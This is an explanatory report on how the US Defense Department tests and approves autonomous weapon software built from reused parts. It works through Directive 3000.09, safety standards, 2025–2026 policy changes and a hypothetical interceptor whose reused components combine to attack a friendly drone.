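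In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs so easy to produce that the main difficulty would become defining the right specification. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz reports on companies building AI tools for software verification and adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

An Anthropic experiment gives some support to this view. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When the model had to work out the rules from the code, it found eight of the bugs by writing informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker verifies, compared with 11 by ordinary code review. When the researchers supplied the broken rule, it found all 21 with proofs and 20 with code review.

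Some of that improvement probably came from the hint, since a rule that the program is known to break also narrows the model's search. Models are also getting better at inferring rules without help. In the same kind of code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs without being given the rules, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 found five. Newer models had memorized some of the bugs from their training, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model had memorized, while Opus 4.5 found one.

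In projects like NASA's, specification was already the harder part in 2015. An AI system that ran the verification without any work from the team would have saved 0.2 of the project's 3.2 months. Today's AI systems could also do much of the other work, such as preparing the models and turning English requirements into formal ones, and tools like AGREE can then check the result for contradictions.

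An AI model can infer a rule from code only if the code contains some trace of it, and the assumptions that fail in reuse often concern the component's new surroundings. For example, the Ariane 4 guidance software contained no information about the Ariane 5 trajectory, so an AI system that read only that code could not have predicted the overflow.

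## US Directive 3000.09: verifying autonomous weapon software built from existing parts

Directive 3000.09 sets the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, and the latest dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the latest revision kept unchanged (Scharre, 2023). The government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, and the policy neither bans weapons that choose their own targets nor requires a person to approve each shot. The practical rules concern testing and approval, and they apply whether a weapon's software is new or comes from older systems.

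### Testing before and after fielding

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing lets engineers check the design while they can still change it, and operational testing has crews use the weapon in combat-like conditions. The tests must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get operator input.

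Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to addressing interaction faults. The directive does not prescribe a method, so a programme could satisfy the wording with a superficial analysis, without testing combinations, searching for unwritten assumptions or running the complete closed-loop tests that the Ariane inquiry recommended. Policy documents usually leave such detail to technical standards.

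After the first full operational test, developers must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded "critical safety features". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for regression testing by name. The 2023 text drops the term and calls for the "best-available" methods, with automated tools where feasible. Tests that satisfy either version could miss a change that creates a new danger but leaves every safety feature intact. For example, the partial update that apparently exposed Patriot's clock error disabled no safety feature.

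Testers must also look for new operating states. Suppose a weapon has four states (standby, tracking, ready and engaging) and can move only from each to the next. If an update lets it go straight from tracking to engaging, the Pentagon's operational test office may order a new test of the whole weapon. But suppose engineers instead retrain the program that recognises targets, and it now mistakes one friendly drone in 100 for an enemy, up from one in 1,000. The general duty to test changes still applies, but a list of states would not show this change because the four states and the steps between them are the same.

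The directive also requires the military to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that need more testing. This is a sensible answer to the reuse problem. Someone with that duty for Patriot in 1991 would have had an obvious reason to ask how long the batteries now ran without a restart.

### Which weapons get a senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design limits the consequences of failures and that someone will monitor the weapon in use. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones.

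That list would cover a change like the one from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, but it works only if somebody recognises the difference as substantial, and the Ariane partners did not.

The Department of Defense exempts several groups of weapons from the senior review. One group is weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as operators supervise them and they engage equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode broadly fits this description. The exemption makes sense because these weapons are useful only if they react quickly, but the 2003 shootdowns involved this kind of weapon. The testing rules still apply to these weapons.

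In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense may waive the directive's senior review, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### What the safety standard asks of existing software

The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system safety standard, for the details of safety engineering. Developers rate software by the worst accident it could contribute to and how much control it has. If that accident could kill someone, software that acts on its own gets the top rating, and so does software that leaves time for an independent safeguard or a person to step in. Software that only gives an operator information is rated two levels lower.

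At the top level, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Two levels down, they can omit the analysis of the design and code. Reusing a program can raise its level even if its code stays the same. For example, if a program that highlighted suspicious objects for an analyst is reused to trigger a launch, its existing evidence may only meet the requirements two levels below its new one. If the developers do not do the missing work, they must record a high risk, and the programme manager has to decide whether to pay for that work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

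MIL-STD-882E is stricter about service history than the civil aviation rules. It states that historical data cannot establish the probability that a software function will fail. It also requires hazard analyses to cover commercial and government-supplied parts and the interfaces between subsystems.

The *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), a companion guide, covers commercial software that arrives without source code or design records. Developers should examine what the software could do wrong in the new system and test it there. They can also put it behind a wrapper, a small program that checks its inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the warehouse cart's braking routine could reject any speed above 255, but only if developers had first found out that 255 was the limit.

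A newer Pentagon instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages more reuse. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that programmes must consider existing and commercial software before they develop new code, and that a person must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Outside components need a risk assessment covering factors including their source, security, dependencies and possible foreign influence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

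These checks guard against sabotage and abandoned code. The reported factors do not include the range of conditions in which a component works, so the Ariane inertial unit, which came from a trusted supplier, would probably have passed the checks.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of starting again.

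A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for verification and testing, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record could help projects that reuse software learn of faults that had done no harm, such as those that blew fuses on the Therac-20. The House version is less specific. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the bill's future was uncertain.

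The Senate draft gives an important role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office already sets the standards for testing changes and approves the test plans of major programmes. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous number. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. It can still write standards, but it has fewer people to notice when a programme's analysis of emergent behaviour is inadequate.

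Other organisations are taking on some of the work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. One new body would develop and test the technology, and another would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. It could also make the tests less independent, because the people who judge a weapon would answer to managers whose task is to field it.

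Monitoring after fielding already looks weak. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to plan before engineers have decided what data a system will record.

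Under a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, the services may no longer repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If one part of the government has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, others facing the same threat must use that evidence. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version of the memo in November.

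The memo responds to a real danger, since a base that waits months for paperwork has no defence in the meantime. But two bases that face the same drones can have different surroundings. One may be beside a civilian airport, or host allies whose drones were never present at the other. A reviewer has to compare the surroundings to know whether the change is material.

### An interceptor built from four existing parts

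A hypothetical example illustrates how the rules and methods would work together. A company builds a system that defends a military base with small interceptor drones, which fly into attacking drones and explode. The system launches an interceptor when it labels a target hostile and receives no friendly IFF reply, unless an operator stops it. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it would probably be exempt from the senior review because it defends a base and operators supervise it.

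The company reuses four parts that each worked well in their previous use: a radar tracker from a border surveillance system, an image classifier from a program that sorted drone videos for analysts, an IFF unit from an older air defence vehicle, and an autopilot from a supplier of survey drones.

| Part | Operating assumption | How it could break | Method that could expose it before use |
|---|---|---|---|
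| Tracker | No other program remembers a track's number after the track ends | The tracker gives the number to a new aircraft while other programs still hold the old results | Contracts between the programs, checked by a proof tool |
| Classifier | Targets look like those in its training images | An ally brings a new type of drone, or an enemy imitates a friendly one | Measuring which combinations the training images cover, then trials with unfamiliar aircraft |
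| IFF unit | Every friendly aircraft has a working transponder and current codes | A small friendly drone carries no transponder, or its transponder loses power | Hazard analysis, then closed-loop tests with silent friendly aircraft |
| Autopilot | Flying home is safe when the radio link fails | An enemy jams the link and armed interceptors return to the base | Hazard analysis of the "fly home" action, then closed-loop tests with jamming |

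The tracker's fault needs no broken part. Suppose the tracker frees a track's number five seconds after the track ends. The classifier keeps each label for 10 seconds, so that a brief loss of the picture does not erase it. The IFF unit keeps each result for 30 seconds, to avoid filling the air with radio challenges. The following could then happen:

1. An attacking drone has track number 12. The classifier labels it hostile, it sends no IFF reply, and an interceptor destroys it.
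2. Six seconds later a friendly drone comes into view on its way home. The tracker gives it number 12.
3. The classifier's old label, "hostile", still belongs to number 12. The IFF unit still holds "no reply" for number 12, so it does not challenge the newcomer.
4. Both conditions for a launch are true, and the system attacks a friendly drone whose transponder works perfectly.

The danger lasts only from the fifth to the tenth second after a track ends. Testers who flew one aircraft at a time would never see it. Combination tests would catch it if testers had listed "track number used in the last 10 seconds" as a condition, which is unlikely unless they already suspected the fault.

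A contract check would find the fault more directly. The tracker guarantees that a number stays unused for five seconds, but the classifier needs 10 seconds and the IFF unit needs 30, so the proof fails. Holding each number back for a minute before reusing it would fix this. But the check works only if the five-second guarantee is written down, and the border system's programmers had no reason to do that because only a person looking at a screen used the numbers.

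The hazard analysis method STPA does not depend on the old documents in the same way. Analysts who asked why the system might order a launch at a friendly aircraft would soon consider an out-of-date label as a possible cause.

The autopilot poses a different problem, because its supplier may have documented the "fly home" rule clearly. The rule that makes a survey drone safer creates a hazard on an interceptor carrying explosives. One jammer could send every interceptor in the air back to the base at once. The company could change the rule, but it would be safer to add a separate device that disarms the explosive when the link fails, whatever the autopilot does. The Therac-20's independent circuits protected patients in the same way.

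### What an enemy and a battlefield add

An enemy looks for the inputs that make a weapon fail and then repeats them. None of the civil cases involved such an opponent. The Ariane 5 trajectory was new to the inertial unit, but it did not change in response to the software.

A failure that is very unlikely to happen by chance can become likely when an enemy is trying to cause it. Suppose an interceptor fails only when it loses the radio link, satellite navigation and the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal together. If each loss happens by chance in one flight out of 100, independently of the others, all three coincide once in a million flights. But an enemy with equipment that jams all three can make them coincide whenever it switches the equipment on. The directive takes account of this problem by requiring tests against adversaries who adapt, but the people playing the enemy in a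 trial can use only the tricks they know or invent.

Realistic trials are also scarce, because each one may destroy an interceptor and a target. After 30 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, all in conditions that resemble future combat.

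Simulation can supply the numbers, but it needs to run the real tracker, classifier and IFF software, because a stand-in for the tracker would probably not reuse track numbers in the same way. The Ariane 5 engineers simulated the inertial units instead of connecting the real ones, and so missed their chance to find the overflow.

Operators have little time to intervene when such a fault occurs. Suppose an attacking drone flies at 50 metres per second, the radar detects it at 3 kilometres, and the interceptor must hit it at least 500 metres from the base. The drone covers those 2,500 metres in 50 seconds. An interceptor flying at 100 metres per second takes five seconds to travel 500 metres, so it must launch within 45 seconds of detection. If tracking and classification take 15 seconds, the operator has 30 seconds to object. If 10 drones arrive together, the operator has three seconds for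 each.

A person can't investigate a doubtful label in three seconds, though that is long enough to press a button. Boeing's engineers assumed that trained pilots would need about four seconds for a simpler task, but real pilots did not respond as expected.

Finally, because the interceptors run identical software, a software fault in one is present in all of them. Suppose 20 bases have 12 interceptors each. If a coalition partner introduces a drone that the classifier labels hostile, all 20 bases will misidentify it, perhaps on the same day. Human crews also misidentify aircraft, but one crew's mistake does not make the other 19 repeat it. The launch rule gives some protection if the new drone answers IFF, but not if it is too small to carry a transponder. Identical software also allows a single correction to repair all 240 interceptors, but that correction needs testing too, or it could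 introduce a new fault at every base.

### Components with no written assumptions

The classifier is the hardest of the four parts to verify. Its developers trained it on labelled images instead of writing rules for recognising a hostile drone. They adjusted its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers matched the labels. Its operating assumptions come from those images, which the company reusing the classifier may never have seen.

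An engineer therefore has little on which to base a classifier's contract. The braking routine's limit of 255 could be worked out from the code, but nothing in a classifier's weights corresponds to "works in haze" or "recognizes this type of drone", and nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true for hostile drones and false for all others. A proof tool could show that a small change in an image's brightness would not alter the label, but not that the label is correct.

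The model's own confidence is not a reliable warning either. A typical classifier calculates a raw score for each label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With raw scores of 4 for "hostile" and 1 for "friendly", the conversion gives about 95% and 5%:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 0.95

The confidence calculation only compares the two labels. It does not measure whether the object resembles anything in the training images. The software has to give an ally's new drone one of the two labels, and it could label the drone "hostile" with 95% confidence.

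Developers can reduce the problem by having the system refuse to label images that differ too much from the training data, and by recording what those data contained. The 2026 software instruction helps a little. According to MeriTalk, it requires teams to record the models and significant datasets they use when AI generates or tests software. A similar record for every classifier in a weapon, listing the sensors, weather, ranges and aircraft types in its training data, would be a rough contract. It would show a new user which conditions are missing, though it would not prove that the classifier works in the listed ones.

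Formal proof is more useful for the software around the classifier. Engineers could prove that the system never launches after a friendly IFF reply or outside a fixed area, whatever label the classifier gives. This is feasible because the launch rule is short and conventional. The proof still depends on the IFF unit and the position data, both of which could be out of date.

The directive treats a weapon's AI elements separately from its other elements. One under secretary must oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements". For the AI elements, the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on how to define and test requirements, and tests must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". A classifier that fails in haze can therefore pass if those requirements omit haze, as the Ariane specification omitted the new trajectory.

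The most direct recent guidance is the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), which covers developmental testing. The challenges it lists include unrealistic or inadequate data, AI components whose performance is unknown in untested scenarios, and immature ways of measuring how people and autonomous systems work together. It recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, testing repeatedly, and combining the evidence as development proceeds.

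Testing each part separately shows engineers its weaknesses early, and it suits a classifier, which can run through thousands of recorded images at little cost. Combining the evidence is harder. The interceptor's tracker, classifier and IFF unit would each have passed all its own tests, and the fault was in how long each one stored a number. Engineers have to rely mostly on repeated tests of the assembled system to find faults like that one.

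The guidebook also recommends open system designs, which let developers replace one supplier's part with another's. This makes reuse easier, but it also creates more combinations to test. If the interceptor has four parts and three interchangeable versions of each, the company could build 81 different weapons. Testing nine well-chosen weapons would cover every pair of versions of different parts, but it could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions are combined.

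The directive requires evidence, before a weapon is fielded, that developers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. With conventional code, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining a classifier to recognise an ally's new drone may alter any of its weights, so it could perform differently on every older type of aircraft. With 50 types of aircraft, six kinds of weather and light, and four distances, there are 1,200 combinations to check again. A computer can test the classifier on recorded images of all of them overnight, but nobody can fly 1,200 trials after every update, so the evidence for an updated weapon will be mostly images and simulation.

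### Can testing ever be enough?

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) draws on normal accident theory to argue that testing can lower the risk of these accidents but not remove it. It compares weapons by the damage they could do before a person regained control. If an operator chooses each target, a faulty weapon can hit one wrong target before the operator notices. A fully autonomous weapon may keep attacking wrong targets until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

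John Borrie, then at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reached a similar view in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Borrie warned that autonomous weapons could cause harm that neither their designers nor their users intended, and that good design and careful operation might not always prevent it.

The Pentagon's approach is staged testing, followed by monitoring and correction. Its supporters can point out that accidents also happen when people decide to fire. People identified the targets and fired the missiles on USS Gettysburg, and the Tornado's loss also involved a crew's decision to launch. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

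The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and restrictions on targets, duration, area and scale. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the US directive an inadequate response to the risks. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want to ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether.

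Scharre is right that no test campaign can rule out every accident, and the arithmetic of failure-free trials supports this without any theory of organisations. But testing can't rule out every accident with a guided missile or a tired crew either, so this limit alone doesn't show that a weapon is unacceptable. Much depends on how much harm a fault could do before someone stopped it. With 12 interceptors that can fly only near one base, the worst case is 12 wrong launches. That could still kill people if one of the targets were a helicopter, but the harm is limited. A weapon that roams over a whole region for days, with thousands of copies in use, has no comparable limit, and 30 successful trials provide very little evidence about its safety.

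Limits on where and how long a weapon operates also make the test evidence more relevant. A weapon confined to one valley for one hour encounters fewer kinds of weather, terrain and friendly aircraft, so testers can cover a larger share of them and test conditions are more likely to match those of use. Combining staged testing with limits therefore works better than using either alone.

The limits need verifying too. If software enforces the one-hour limit, it depends on a clock, which could be wrong, as Patriot's was. If the interceptor uses satellite navigation to stay within 3 kilometres of the base, an enemy could move the boundary by sending false signals. A physical limit is harder to defeat. At 100 metres per second, a one-minute battery would limit the interceptor to 6 kilometres of flight even if its software failed, while a 10-minute battery would allow 60.

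Military pressure favours fewer limits on autonomous weapons, including less human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine also states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person always takes part in critical decisions. If 10 drones attacked a base at once, that person could have three seconds to decide on each target.
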